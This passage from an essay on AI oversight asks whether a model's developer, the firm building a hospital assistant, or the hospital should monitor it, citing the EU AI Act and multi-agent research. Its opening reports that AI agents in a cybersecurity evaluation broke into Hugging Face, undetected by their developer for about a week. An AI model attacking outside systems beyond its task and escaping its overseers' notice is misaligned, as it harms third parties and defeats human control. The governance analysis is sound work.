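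Making one organization responsible for every part of a system doesn't ensure that anyone there monitors the whole system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was responsible for the model, the agents and the test, so no division of responsibility between companies hid the aim from the people in charge. OpenAI still took about a week to conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

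### Developer, builder or user

The model's developer can influence the most products, because only it can retrain the model behind them all. Rare mistakes are also easier to find across many customers. Suppose the assistant confuses two drugs once in 100,000 assessments. A hospital with 400 assessments a day would see this about three times in two years and might attribute it to chance. Across 200 such hospitals, it would happen nearly 300 times a year.

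But the developer would have to hear about these cases. It doesn't treat the patients, and some customers won't let it store their data. If it has published the weights, others can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't observe it. The developer also can't easily tell from a single request whether the answer will help a doctor, a student or a poisoner.

The firm that builds the system knows more about what the assistant is supposed to do. It chooses the tools and can make the software require approval before each important action. It can also test the model and scaffold together, as the hospital will use them. But approval requests make a product slower and more annoying, so the firm has a commercial reason to limit them. If it can access the model only through the developer's servers, it can't inspect the weights, and it may not know why the assistant's behaviour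 has changed.

The hospital's staff are closest to the patient, so they can notice when a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit and ignore it at once without asking either company. If the hospital has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may present a risk, Article 26 also requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But the hospital's overseer depends on the two companies for nearly everything she knows about how the assistant works. If she has 72 seconds per case, she may be unable to catch its mistakes but still be blamed for them. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone.

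The firm seems best placed to design the oversight of the hospital's assistant, because it knows both the scaffold and what the hospital bought the assistant to do. The hospital should still be able to stop the assistant without anyone else's consent, and the developer should have to investigate failures that recur across its customers. The Act comes close to this arrangement, but it doesn't require the hospital to show that its overseers have enough time.

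This works less well when systems from different organizations deal with each other. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems where one organization governs all the agents, systems where several organizations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the last two, no single organization can control the whole system, and failures can arise from the interaction between agents.

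The Act covers part of this problem. Article 14 requires oversight to address foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and Article 3 defines such misuse to include use that results from interaction with other AI systems. The firm therefore has to plan for some of these encounters. But each overseer can stop only her own organization's agent. If the hospital's agent orders saline from a wholesaler's agent and a communication error between them turns 100 bags into 100,000, each overseer may see only an order that the other side has confirmed.
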